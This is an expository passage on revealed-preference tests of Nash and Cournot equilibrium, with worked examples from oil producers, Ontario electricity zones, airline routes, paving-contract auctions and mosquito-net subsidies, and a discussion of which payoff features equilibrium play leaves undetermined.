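| What the observer knows or assumes | Records that fit, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| One person makes every decision | 6 |
| The entry tree, with two firms in subgame-perfect equilibrium | 8 |
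| The entry tree, with two firms in Nash equilibrium | 10 |
| Backward induction in an unknown tree where each result appears once | 12 |
| Backward induction in an unknown tree where results may appear repeatedly | 24 |

An observer who knows that the newcomer moves first and the incumbent second can rule out two thirds of the records as inconsistent with backward induction. If the observer knows neither the order nor the number of moves, every record is consistent with it, and collecting more choices of the same kind can't change that.

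## How is equilibrium tested with prices and quantities?

The tests so far require someone to take actions or outcomes away from the players. Nobody can do this to oil-producing countries, but an economist who studies a market already knows that firms want profit and consumers want more goods for their money. Demand and prices also change over time, which alters what each action would earn or buy. Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013), in *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, point out that this reverses the approach of Sprumont, Ray and Zhou, and Galambos, where payoffs stay fixed and the available actions vary. The market tests follow one set of players over time rather than comparing many groups.

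### Budgets that depend on other people

These tests build on Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem about a single consumer, which Krishnamurthy (2025) restates in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. On each date t, the observer sees the prices pₜ and the bundle of goods xₜ that the consumer bought. Write pₜ·x for the cost of bundle x at those prices. Some utility function that rises with every good fits the purchases exactly when there are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0 such that, for all dates s and t,

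uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on date t, and λₜ is the value of an extra euro on that date. If xₛ would have cost less than xₜ on date t, the inequality implies that xₛ has lower utility than xₜ. Two bundles therefore refute the theory if each would have been cheaper on the date when the consumer bought the other. A linear program can find values of uₜ and λₜ that satisfy the inequalities or show that none exist.

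Afriat's theorem assumes that the consumer takes prices as given. In *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, Forges and Minelli (2006) allow the consumer's purchases to affect the price. They describe the bundles available on date t with an increasing, continuous function gₜ, which is zero at the chosen bundle and at most zero at every other available bundle. The theorem still holds with gₜ(xₛ) in place of pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

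They apply this result to market games, in which traders bring goods or money to a market and the total amounts determine the prices. The other traders' actions affect a trader only by determining which bundles that trader can obtain. The traders are in Nash equilibrium when each has chosen their favourite of these bundles, so the observer can test each trader separately. The observer can also compare a trader's choices when the others acted differently, which the basic test for simultaneous games does not allow. The test requires knowing the market's rules and what each trader ends up with.

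For example, suppose the other traders offer 10 sacks of grain and bid 10 coins in total, and the market divides the grain in proportion to the bids. A trader with 20 coins bids 10, gets 5 sacks at 2 coins each, and keeps 10 coins. On another day the trader has 24 coins, and the others offer 16 sacks and bid 22 coins. The trader bids 22, gets 8 sacks and keeps 2 coins, although they could have had 5 sacks and kept 10 coins.

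These choices look contradictory if the trader takes prices as given. At 2 coins a sack, 8 sacks would have cost 16 coins on the first day, leaving 4. But a bid of 18 coins would have raised the price to 2.8 and bought only 6.4 sacks, so the trader could not have bought 8 sacks and kept 2 coins. Forges and Minelli suggest that if the data pass a test that allows for the trader's effect on prices but fail one that does not, this is evidence that the trader is rational and aware of that effect.

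### The Cournot test

In Antoine Cournot's model, firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to produce. The price depends on their total output. A Cournot equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

Carvajal and colleagues suppose that the observer sees the price Pₜ and each firm's output Qᵢₜ on several dates, but knows neither costs nor demand. Each firm's cost function stays the same throughout. Demand may change in any way between dates, as long as higher total output never raises the price.

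A firm that sells one more unit receives the price for it but slightly lowers the price of all its other units. At the most profitable output, the net gain equals the firm's marginal cost δᵢₜ, the cost of producing one more unit:

Pₜ + Qᵢₜ Pₜ′ = δᵢₜ,

where Pₜ′ is the slope of the demand curve, which is negative or zero. Rearranging gives

(Pₜ − δᵢₜ) / Qᵢₜ = −Pₜ′.

All the firms face the same demand curve, so the right-hand side is the same for each. On every date, price minus marginal cost, divided by output, must therefore be equal across firms and at least zero. A firm that sells twice as much as another must have twice the markup over marginal cost.

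The second condition connects the dates. Carvajal and colleagues assume that costs are convex, meaning that a firm's marginal cost never falls as its output rises. For any firm i and dates s and t,

(δᵢₜ − δᵢₛ)(Qᵢₜ − Qᵢₛ) ≥ 0.

The observer knows the prices and outputs, so both conditions are linear in the unknown marginal costs, and a linear program can be used to search for nonnegative marginal costs that satisfy both. The data fit a Cournot equilibrium with convex costs exactly when such marginal costs exist. To prove that their existence is sufficient, Carvajal and colleagues draw a straight demand line through each date's price and total output, with the slope given by the common ratio. They then construct a convex cost function for each firm with these marginal costs. With these curves, any output that satisfies the first-order condition maximises the firm's profit.

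One of their examples has two firms and two dates:

| Date | Price | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60 | 110 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

Both firms cut output and the price rises, which might make a regulator suspect collusion. On date 2, firm 1 sells half as much as firm 2, so in a Cournot equilibrium its markup is half as large. Firm 2's markup can't exceed the price of 10, so firm 1's is at most 5, and its marginal cost at 50 units is at least 5. With convex costs, its marginal cost at the 60 units it sold on date 1 is also at least 5. But the price on date 1 is only 4, so firm 1 would have done better to produce less. The data therefore do not fit a Cournot equilibrium with convex costs.

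If the price on date 1 had been 6, the data would have passed the test. The linear program would also have shown, without any accounting data, that firm 1's marginal cost at 50 units was between 5 and 6.

The observer may not need prices. Suppose firm 1 produces 20 units and firm 2 produces 15, and later firm 1 produces 15 and firm 2 produces 16. If demand slopes strictly downwards, the larger firm on each date must have the lower marginal cost. Firm 1's marginal cost is therefore lower on the first date. It can't rise when firm 1 cuts its output, and firm 2's can't fall when firm 2 expands, so firm 1's must still be lower on the second date. But firm 2 is then the larger firm, which is a contradiction. Carvajal and colleagues develop this into a test that allows for unobserved cost changes that affect all firms alike. Like the strong axiom, the test rules out certain cycles, but in comparisons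 of marginal cost.

The test requires convex costs, because without convexity firm 1's marginal cost at 50 units would place no limit on its marginal cost at 60. Carvajal and colleagues prove that if costs need only increase with output, any data in which no firm repeats an output are consistent with a Cournot equilibrium.

Passing the test does not rule out collusion, because collusion is consistent with any data of this kind. If all firms have the same tiny, constant marginal cost, a cartel's total profit doesn't depend on how its members divide production, and on each date some demand curve makes the observed total output the most profitable one. More generally, suppose firm i acts as if changing its output by one unit changed the industry's total by θᵢ units. In Cournot's model θᵢ is 1 for every firm, and higher values mean less competitive behaviour. The common ratio then has θᵢQᵢₜ in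 place of Qᵢₜ, so multiplying every θᵢ by the same positive number does not affect whether the data pass. The test therefore checks whether θᵢ is the same for all firms, and a failure rules out every common positive value, including Cournot's.

### Oil producers

Carvajal and colleagues apply the test to crude oil, using monthly output from January 1973 to April 2009 for twelve members of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC and seven other countries. They divide the data into short periods and test every combination of a given number of countries. Two OPEC members over three months, for example, give 28,644 data sets, of which 8,138 fail. The table shows the share of data sets that fail:

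| Countries in each data set | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OPEC members | 28% | 65% | 90% |
| 3 OPEC members | 54% | 89% | 99% |
| 6 OPEC members | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 OPEC members | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 non-members | 44% | 83% | 96% |
| 3 non-members | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 non-members | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 non-members | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The failure rate must rise with the number of countries and months, because a data set can pass only if every smaller set within it passes. The figures for two countries and three months are more striking, because the test allows any demand curve for each month and any convex costs. These figures aren't evidence of a cartel, however, since countries outside OPEC fail the test more often than OPEC members.

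The short periods make it less likely that costs changed between observations, but a strike or a damaged pipeline could still raise one country's costs for a month and make the data fail the test. Small recording errors could also cause the data to fail. In the example without prices, the contradiction disappears if firm 2's second output was really 14 instead of 16.

Martinez (2022) addresses this second problem in *Cournot rationalizability and measurement error*. The test checks whether there is a distribution of errors under which the true outputs satisfy the Cournot conditions and the errors, valued at market prices, average zero. Martinez applies it to the same oil data for Saudi Arabia, the United States, Iran, China, Mexico and Venezuela, treating each half-year as a separate game. The Cournot model is no longer rejected at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.99 for 1973 to 2008, and the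 lowest for any shorter period is 0.64, for 2001 to 2008.

These results weaken the case against the Cournot model, but they are not strong evidence for it. Large errors can cancel out on average, so a test that allows them may accept almost any data. Martinez lists simulations "to check if test has any bite" as future work.

### One function for several players

Consumers can also affect each other directly, as when people buy things to keep up with their neighbours. *A testable model of consumption with externalities* (Deb, 2009) studies consumers whose utility depends on other people's purchases as well as their own. The observer sees prices and each person's purchases, and checks whether each person bought what was best for them given what the others bought. This requirement alone places few restrictions on the data, so Deb adds the assumption that the consumers are playing a potential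 game.

In a potential game, a single function V rises whenever a player gains by changing only their own action and falls whenever they lose by it. The prisoner's dilemma with euro payments is an example if players care only about their own earnings. Each player gains €1 by switching to U or L, whatever the other does, so V can be 0 at (D, R), 1 at (U, R) and (D, L), and 2 at (U, L). V is highest at (U, L) even though both players earn more at (D, R), so it does not measure how well off the players are. Matching pennies has no potential because a series of switches, each profitable for the player who makes it, leads back to the starting actions, and V would have to rise at every step.

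Suppose V is smooth and concave, and each player has a separate budget. If no player can raise V alone, then no joint change can raise it either. The Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles that maximise V. The players behave like one consumer with utility V, except that this consumer has several budgets and can't move money between them. For n players, the counterpart of Afriat's inequalities is

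vₛ ≤ vₜ + λₜ¹ pₜ·(xₛ¹ − xₜ¹) + … + λₜⁿ pₜ·(xₛⁿ − xₜⁿ),

where xₜⁱ is player i's bundle on date t, vₜ is the potential on that date, and every λₜⁱ is positive. This is again a linear program. With one player, it is Afriat's test.

Here is a small example with two households and two goods, A and B:

| Date | Price of A | Price of B | Household 1 buys | Household 2 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2 | €1 | 2 A and 1 B | 1 A and 2 B |
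| 2 | €1 | €2 | 1 A and 2 B | 2 A and 1 B |

Household 1 fails Afriat's test because it spends €5 on each date, although the bundle it bought on the other date would have cost only €4. But the two households together pass Deb's test. Household 2's other bundle would have cost €1 more on each date, which offsets the €1 that household 1 would have saved if every λ is 1 and v is the same on both dates. One potential that fits is the smaller of 2A + B and A + 2B, where A and B now stand for the households' combined purchases. Both households then want the combined purchases to be balanced, so household 1 buys more of the expensive good because household 2 buys less of it.

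If household 2 had instead bought the same bundles as household 1, both terms would be negative on each date, and no choice of numbers would satisfy the inequalities. Deb's test can therefore refute equilibrium, but it is easy to pass. With two dates, the whole group passes if, on at least one date, one player's bundle from the other date would have cost more than the bundle that player bought, because the analyst can give that player a large λ.

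Without a potential, even the two identical households would pass. Each sees the other buy something different on the second date, and its preferences may depend on those purchases in any way. Carvajal's earlier proof for players who choose numbers from continuous ranges shows how much freedom this gives the analyst. It gives player i the utility

−(aᵢ − Φᵢ(a₋ᵢ))²,

where aᵢ is the player's own number and Φᵢ(a₋ᵢ) is their best reply to the others' numbers. If the others never repeat the same combination, the analyst can draw Φᵢ through all the observed choices, and every observation becomes an equilibrium. Requiring each observed equilibrium to be locally unique, with no other equilibrium close to it, doesn't make the test any stricter. A potential removes much of this freedom because the same function has to explain every player's replies.

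### Testing noisy data

*Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy, 2015) adapts Deb's test to purchases that the observer measures with error. It adds the same amount Φ to every cost difference pₜ·(xₛⁱ − xₜⁱ) in the test's inequalities and finds the smallest Φ ≥ 0 for which they have a solution. Checking whether a given Φ works is a linear program, so a computer can search for the smallest one by trying different values.

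If the true purchases fit a concave potential game, this smallest Φ can't be larger than a quantity M that depends only on the prices and the measurement errors. M is the largest total, for any pair of dates, of the size of the change in the error's cost between the two dates, added up over all players. An analyst who knows how the errors are distributed can simulate M many times. Rejecting equilibrium only when the smallest Φ exceeds 95% of the simulated values keeps the risk of rejecting a true hypothesis below 5%.

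The opposite mistake, accepting random behaviour as equilibrium, is harder to control. Gharehshiran and colleagues simulate a social network whose operator sets up two fake accounts to catch malicious ones. The operator varies how strictly each fake account checks other users, which acts like a price. Malicious accounts choose how many of each fake account's friends and followers to target by maximising a shared potential function, while ordinary users choose at random. With three users and 20 observations, the test still accepts random behaviour about 30% of the time, even after an algorithm has adjusted the checks to reduce this error. Because the simulated malicious accounts follow the theory by design, the simulation does not show that real ones do.

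They also use real data on electricity consumption in the ten zones of Ontario's power grid over 79 days from January 2014. Each day has two prices, one for the hours before noon and one for the hours after. No zone passes Afriat's test on its own. Measurement error could plausibly explain the failures of six zones, but not those of Essa, West, Toronto and East. Together, the ten zones pass Deb's test without allowance for error.

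Gharehshiran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the zones are playing a potential game. But a group of ten can pass easily, since one zone may offset the inconsistencies of the other nine, and the researchers don't report how often random consumption would pass. They also infer from the estimated potential that the zones prefer to use power before noon. The estimate consists of flat pieces whose slopes are proportional to the prices on particular days, so the rate at which a zone would trade power after noon for power before noon is always one of the observed price ratios. The estimate therefore provides little information about preferences beyond the prices.

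Krishnamurthy's 2025 monograph presents these tests as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. It also describes a test of cooperation for agents who each want more goods for themselves and don't care what the others consume. This assumption rules out the completely opposed rankings that earlier made Pareto optimality impossible to refute. The observer sees the group's total purchases and at least part of what each member consumed. The data are consistent with cooperation if the remaining purchases can be divided among the members so that each member's consumption passes Afriat's test.

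Krishnamurthy's main application is a radar that divides its attention among several targets. A drone changes its movements, which alters how hard it is to track, and checks whether the radar's responses satisfy Afriat's inequalities. If they do, the drone's operator can estimate the radar's objective and predict its next response. But the radar can guard against this by choosing responses that only just satisfy the inequalities, which makes its objective harder to identify but slightly reduces its performance.

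## How is equilibrium tested across many groups with different preferences?

The Cournot test follows the same countries from month to month, but many data sets have no repeated observations. An economist studying which airlines fly which routes may observe thousands of routes only once each, and costs and customers differ from route to route. Any single profile of choices is an equilibrium for some preferences, so thousands of profiles are also consistent with equilibrium if each group can have its own preferences.

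A test is still possible if the analyst assumes that the mix of preferences among the groups is the same in all circumstances, and that a player's best action moves in a known direction when circumstances or the other players' actions change. Equilibrium then rules out some patterns in how often groups choose each action, even though no single group's choices can contradict it.

### When best responses move in a known direction

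Actions are strategic complements if each player's best response rises or stays the same when the others raise their actions. For example, a petrol station can usually charge more if the station across the road does. Actions are strategic substitutes if the best response falls or stays the same, as when a shop is less likely to open in a town where a competitor is opening.

Quah and Shirai (2015), in *A revealed preference theory of monotone choice and strategic complementarity*, test for strategic complements in one group that the observer sees several times. Each action is a number. Write ξ for everything else that affects a player, which includes the others' actions and outside circumstances such as costs. The player's preferences have strict single-crossing differences if, for any actions x″ > x′ and any ξ″ > ξ′,

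(x″, ξ′) ≽ (x′, ξ′) implies (x″, ξ″) ≻ (x′, ξ″).

For example, if a station likes a price of €4 at least as much as €3 when its rival charges €5, it must strictly prefer €4 to €3 when the rival charges €6. As in the earlier tests, requiring a strict preference rules out complete indifference.

Suppose the station can charge anything from €3 to €6. It charges €4 when the rival charges €5, but €3 when the rival charges €6. The first choice implies that €4 is at least as good as €3 against €5. Under single-crossing differences, €4 must then be strictly better than €3 against €6, yet the station chose €3. The basic test for simultaneous games, which does not compare choices across different rival prices, would pass these data because the rival never repeats a price.

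A violation can also involve a chain of choices. Suppose the station again charges €4 against €5. Against €6, it charges €3 when it can charge between €1 and €3, and €1 when it can charge between €1 and €5. Its preferences against €6 then form a cycle: €4 is better than €3, €3 is at least as good as €1, and €1 is at least as good as €4.

Quah and Shirai's axiom of revealed complementarity rules out both patterns. Suppose a player chose action a under ξ and a lower action a′ under a higher ξ′. If a chain of choices under ξ leads from a to a′, no chain of choices under ξ′ may lead from a′ back to a. When each player's available actions always form an unbroken range, the data fit Nash equilibrium with strategic complements if and only if every player's choices satisfy this axiom.

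The axiom isn't enough if the range has gaps. Suppose a player chooses 3 from {1, 3}, then 1 from {1, 2} under a higher ξ, and then 2 from {2, 3} under a still higher ξ. These choices satisfy the axiom, but the first implies that 3 is better than 1 in the second situation. The player's choice there implies that 1 is at least as good as 2, so 3 is also better than 2. Then 3 must still be better than 2 in the third situation, which contradicts the player's choice of 2.

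Games with strategic complements always have an equilibrium in pure strategies, so they avoid the difficulty that matching pennies caused for Sprumont's test. The analyst can also use the data to predict play in a new game. A profile could be an equilibrium of the new game exactly when adding it to the data as an observed choice does not violate the axiom.

### A population of types

Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2025), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, extend this approach to many groups that the observer sees once each. In their main example, two firms decide whether to enter a market, and each is less keen to enter if the other does. Suppose that firm 2 is in a weak position in some markets and a strong one in others, while firm 1's position is always the same. These frequencies come from their example:

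| Firms that enter | Markets out of 12, firm 2 weak | Markets out of 12, firm 2 strong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 1 |
| Only firm 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Only firm 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 3 |

A type is a list of what a pair of firms would do in each circumstance. With four possible outcomes in each of two circumstances, there are 16 types, but only eight fit equilibrium with single-crossing differences. Lazzati and colleagues pick out these eight using the revealed monotonicity axiom. If a firm enters in one circumstance, it must also enter in a second where its own position is at least as good, unless its rival enters in the second but not the first.

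The test checks whether some mix of the permitted types reproduces the observed frequencies. Here one does:

| What the pair does when firm 2 is weak | What it does when firm 2 is strong | Pairs out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither enters | Neither enters | 1 |
| Neither enters | Only firm 2 enters | 2 |
| Only firm 2 enters | Only firm 2 enters | 3 |
| Only firm 1 enters | Only firm 1 enters | 3 |
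| Only firm 1 enters | Both enter | 1 |
| Both enter | Both enter | 2 |

The observer never sees the same pair in both circumstances, so this mix may not be the true one. But Lazzati and colleagues prove that the data fit the theory if and only if some mix of permitted types can account for them.

In this example, the data would fail the test if both firms entered only one of the 12 markets where firm 2 is strong. Any pair that would both enter when firm 2 is weak would also both enter when it is strong, so the number of these markets that both enter can't be below two. It also can't be above six, because firm 1 enters only six of the 12 markets where firm 2 is weak, and if it enters alongside a strong firm 2, it would also enter when firm 2 is weak, whatever firm 2 did.

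One of the permitted types looks odd because only firm 2 enters when firm 2 is weak, and only firm 1 enters when firm 2 is strong. This can happen if each firm wants to enter exactly when the other stays out, since both circumstances then have two equilibria and the pair may settle on either. Because the list includes such types, the analyst doesn't need to assume anything about how groups choose among equilibria. The preferences of the firms in a pair may also be related in any way.

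Economists usually assume more, for instance that a firm's profit is a weighted sum of its advantages plus an unobserved term, with the same weights for every firm. In the full example, firm 2 can have advantage A or B, and the table above shows the effect of B. If firm 2 has A instead, both firms enter in four of 12 markets and neither enters in two. A therefore has a larger effect than B on how often both enter, but a smaller effect on how often neither does. A mix of types can explain this because some firms may gain more from A and others from B, but the usual model can't because it requires one advantage to be worth more than the other to every firm.

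Lazzati and colleagues drew 100 simulated samples from a similar population. Ninety-two passed their test, and none passed a test of the usual model. A rejection of the usual model may therefore have nothing to do with whether firms are in equilibrium.

### Searching for the right mix

The number of types grows quickly. Eight circumstances give 65,536 types, and 64 circumstances give about 3 × 10³⁸. Lazzati and colleagues avoid listing them all by using column generation, a method that adds types only as they are needed:

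1. Start with a short list of types, such as those in which every player always takes the same action.
2. Find the mix of these types that comes closest to the observed frequencies.
3. Search for a permitted type that would bring the mix closer. The revealed monotonicity axiom can be written as a set of linear inequalities, so an optimisation program can find such a type without going through them one by one.
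4. Add this type to the list and return to step 2. If there is no such type, stop.

The remaining gap is then the smallest possible under any mix of permitted types. Even if the theory is true, sampling error usually leaves some gap. The analyst therefore simulates many samples from a population that fits the theory and counts how often the simulated gap is larger than the observed one.

### Airline routes

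Lazzati and colleagues apply the test to 7,882 airline routes from the second quarter of 2010, using data that Brendan Kline and Elie Tamer had prepared. They treat all low-cost carriers as one firm and all other airlines as another. Each firm either serves a route or doesn't.

Three variables describe a route. Market size is the population at the two ends. Each firm also has a market presence, which measures how many of the routes from the two airports its airlines already serve. Each variable is either above or below its median, which gives eight circumstances. The table shows two of them, both for smaller markets where the other airlines' presence is low:

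| Firms that serve the route | Low-cost presence low | Low-cost presence high |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.4% | 19.4% |
| Only other airlines | 68.2% | 36.7% |
| Only low-cost carriers | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.9% | 18.6% |

Only 482 of the 65,536 types satisfy the axiom, but a mix of these comes close enough to the data that the test doesn't reject equilibrium (p = 0.138).

The analyst can then calculate the largest share of the mix that certain types could make up. Low-cost carriers could be ignoring the other airlines' decisions on at most 92.3% of routes, and the other airlines could be ignoring theirs on at most 79.0%. If the model is right, each must therefore respond to the other on some routes.

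The fitted model also gives an upper limit on how often an outcome could occur if only the equilibrium changed. In the right-hand column above, the other airlines alone serve 36.7% of routes. This outcome could be an equilibrium on at most 50.3% of routes, so raising its share above that would require a policymaker to change the firms' payoffs. In some circumstances, the limit is much further from the observed share. In larger markets where both firms have low presence, low-cost carriers alone serve only 0.1% of routes, but this outcome could be an equilibrium on up to 61.6%. To predict play in circumstances nobody has observed, the analyst adds those circumstances to each type's list and again looks for the mixes that fit.

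The favourable test result depends on how finely the analyst divides the variables:

| Levels of each firm's presence | Levels of market size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.412 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.000 |

Dividing presence into as few as three levels leads to a clear rejection. Lazzati and colleagues don't know why. Firms may not be in equilibrium, or their best responses may not move in the assumed direction. The problem could also be treating several competing airlines as one firm, or assuming that the mix of preferences is the same in all circumstances.

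### Are circumstances unrelated to preferences?

That last assumption is the most doubtful part of the test. An airline may serve many routes from an airport because its costs there are low or its customers are loyal. Routes where it has a high presence would then have a different mix of payoffs from other routes, for reasons the observer can't see.

This could make players fail the test even if they were all in equilibrium. In the example with 12 markets, suppose firm 1 has higher costs in the places where firm 2 is strong. Both firms might then enter fewer markets there, which the test would count as a violation. A difference in preferences could also hide a real violation.

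Lazzati and colleagues reply that the assumption is common in applied work and makes the test practical. An analyst who has a different view of how preferences vary with circumstances can replace it, and the computation changes little if the new assumption is also linear in the weights on types. The analyst can also correct the frequencies before the test with instrumental variables, which affect circumstances but are unrelated to preferences. Some assumption is necessary, though, because every data set passes if the mix of types can vary freely from one circumstance to another.

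This reply shows how to relax the assumption, but doesn't justify making it for airlines. Lazzati and colleagues make no such correction in their application. Presence is the variable most open to the objection, and the model fails when they divide it more finely. The assumption is much safer in an experiment, where the researcher can assign groups to circumstances at random.

### When players have private information

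The tests so far require each player's action to be best given what the others did. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders don't know how much the others value the item, so they can't predict exactly what the others will bid. The winner may learn afterwards that a lower bid would have won. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy specifies an action for each type they might be, such as each value they might place on the item. Each strategy must be best on average, given how likely the other players' types are. Lazzati, Quah and Shirai suggested in *Nonparametric analysis of monotone choice* (2018) that their approach could cover such games.

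In *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether players with higher types take higher actions, as they should in many equilibria of such games. They assume that players are risk neutral, use the same strategy, and draw their types independently from the same distribution. A player's payoff is their type v multiplied by what they receive, minus what they pay.

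Let P(b) be what a player can expect to receive from action b, and T(b) what they can expect to pay. In an auction, P(b) is the probability of winning with a bid of b. The observer can calculate both from the rules and the distribution of observed actions. At the best action, the gain from a slightly higher action equals its cost, so vP′(b) = T′(b). The player's type must therefore be

ξ(b) = T′(b) / P′(b),

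where ξ now stands for the type that an action reveals. Hsu and colleagues prove that the actions fit an equilibrium with strictly increasing strategies exactly when they are independent draws from one distribution and ξ(b) rises with b. The data then also determine the distribution of types completely. The earlier tests could not recover so much about payoffs, because they didn't assume this form for them.

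For an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their bid,

ξ(b) = b + G(b) / ((N − 1)g(b)),

where N is the number of bidders, G(b) is the share of bids at or below b, and g(b) is the density of bids at b. If two bidders' bids are spread evenly between €0 and €50, then ξ(b) = 2b, so someone who bids €30 must value the item at €60.

Now suppose that 10% of bids are spread evenly between €0 and €50, and 90% between €50 and €100. Just below €50, a slightly higher bid would beat few additional rivals, so only someone who valued the item at about €100 would bid that much. Just above €50, a slightly higher bid would beat many more rivals, so someone who stops there must value the item at only about €56. The person who values the item more would therefore bid less, which is inconsistent with equilibrium.

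Some games always pass this check. Under the demand conditions that Hsu and colleagues assume, ξ always rises in Cournot competition if marginal costs are constant or increasing, whatever the firms do. The test is more useful for auctions, but it can miss small violations. In simulations with two bidders, it detected a mild violation no more often than chance would, even with 500 auctions. It detected a severe one in about 70% of samples with 100 auctions and in all samples with 500.

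Hsu and colleagues apply the test to auctions for road-paving contracts, where the lowest bid wins. They find no strong evidence against increasing strategies in California, where there was no sign of collusion. The Swedish and Finnish data come from years when bidders were running cartels. In Sweden, the p-value is about 0.04 for the 67 auctions with five bidders, or between 0.08 and 0.09 after allowing for the area to be paved. This evidence is modest because they ran separate tests for different numbers of bidders. They find no evidence against increasing strategies in Finland, although an earlier study of the same markets concluded that the Finnish cartel had affected bids more than the Swedish one.

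## What do equilibrium choices leave undetermined about the players' objectives?

Without an assumption about the form of payoffs, such as the one the auction test of Hsu and colleagues makes, the only preferences we can infer from data that pass a test for equilibrium are each player's rankings of profiles that differ only in that player's own action, so we learn nothing about what a player would like the others to do.

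### Payoffs that depend only on the others' actions

To see how much this leaves open, let uᵢ be player i's payoff and fᵢ any function of the other players' actions. Define a new payoff

vᵢ(s_i, s_-i) = uᵢ(s_i, s_-i) + fᵢ(s_-i).

If player i deviates from s_i to t_i, the payoff changes by

vᵢ(t_i, s_-i) − vᵢ(s_i, s_-i) = uᵢ(t_i, s_-i) − uᵢ(s_i, s_-i),

because fᵢ(s_-i) appears in both terms and cancels. A deviation is therefore profitable under vᵢ exactly when it is profitable under uᵢ, and the two payoffs give the same equilibria. Taking actions away from the players removes some deviations and leaves the others as they were, so the equilibria also agree in every restricted game. Even Sprumont's complete record can't distinguish uᵢ from vᵢ. Mixed strategies don't help either, since fᵢ adds the same amount on average whatever player i does.

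Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Now subtract 5 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates:

| First player, second player | Original payoffs | Altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
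| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In both games, defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects, so defection is dominant. But mutual defection is the best possible result for both players in the altered game, whereas in the original each would gain 2 if both cooperated instead.

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, show that such a change is possible in any finite game with at least one pure equilibrium. It takes two steps:

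1. For each player, look at each combination of the others' actions that is part of some equilibrium. Subtract the player's equilibrium payoff from all their payoffs against that combination. Every equilibrium now gives everyone zero, and no other action against the same combination gives the player more than zero.
2. Against every other combination, subtract a number large enough to make all the player's payoffs negative.

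No profile now gives anyone more than zero. If a profile gives everyone exactly zero, nobody can gain by deviating, so it is an equilibrium. At every other profile, somebody gets less than zero. The equilibria are therefore exactly the Pareto-optimal profiles.

This resembles Sprumont's result that two players' single-valued equilibrium choices are also always consistent with Pareto optimality. But Candogan and colleagues alter the payoffs of only one game, and the same alteration may not work in its restricted versions. In the earlier example of three players in a circle, no single alteration works in all the restricted versions.

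Equilibrium choices leave much of the players' payoffs undetermined. In a 2 × 2 game, each player has four payoffs. Even if an observer knew exactly how much the row player gains from playing U instead of D, against L and against R, two of the four would remain free, because those gains don't fix the level of the player's payoffs in either column. If each player has ten actions, ten of a player's 100 payoffs remain free in this way.

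### Welfare, altruism and gains from cooperation

The three pairs of rankings for the earlier prisoner's dilemma showed that an observer can't tell from equilibrium play alone whether players are missing an opportunity to cooperate. Someone who watches two people defect in every round may suspect a prisoner's dilemma and propose an enforceable agreement to cooperate. But if the players have the altered payoffs, that agreement would leave both with the worst result in the table.

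A player's choice to defect also doesn't show whether the player is selfish. In the original game, defecting lowers the other player's payoff by 3 or 4. In the altered game, it raises the other player's payoff by 1 or 2, so someone who cared only about the other's payoff would also defect. An experimenter who pays the subjects knows how each action affects the other's earnings and can use this to look for altruism. But the earlier experiments showed that subjects don't always value a result by the money they earn.

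Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2019) encountered the problem with real data in *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*. In an experiment in 11 villages in rural Kenya, households could buy a mosquito net at a randomly assigned price. Households are more likely to buy a net if they expect more of their neighbours to buy one, and there are at least two possible reasons. They may like to do as others do, or they may fear that mosquitoes repelled by their neighbours' nets will come to them.

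Suppose that when neighbours buy more nets, the value of buying one rises by €1 relative to not buying. If the reason is conformity, households with a net are €1 better off and those without one are unaffected. If the reason is health, households with a net are unaffected because they are protected anyway, and those without one are €1 worse off. Both options are worth €1 less under the health explanation than under the conformity explanation, so the two explanations imply the same choices. The €1 difference depends only on the others' actions, like the 5 in the prisoner's dilemma.

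The difference matters for a subsidy that only poorer households can claim. The choices are enough to predict how many nets people will buy, but not whether the subsidy makes people better off overall. It could harm ineligible households, and Bhattacharya and colleagues find that its overall effect on welfare could be positive or negative. In models without social effects, economists can set the value of not buying to zero without affecting the results. Here that value may change as neighbours buy nets, so setting it to zero would assume that neighbours' nets have no effect on the health of people who don't buy one.

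Bhattacharya and colleagues can still calculate upper and lower bounds on the average effect. The bounds are further apart when neighbours have more influence and when the subsidy changes their purchases more. The bounds are equal if neighbours affect only the value of buying, or only the value of not buying, but choice data can't test either assumption. The researchers suggest surveying households about the separate reasons.

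### Rescaling, constant payoffs and unseen equilibria

Choices also leave the scale of payoffs open. When players choose pure strategies, only how a player ranks their own actions matters, so an analyst can stretch or shrink the player's payoffs by a different amount for each combination of the others' actions. *A Theory of Network Games Part I* (Root and Sadler, 2026) gives the general rule that two payoff functions rank a player's own actions the same way exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and this function may change with the others' actions.

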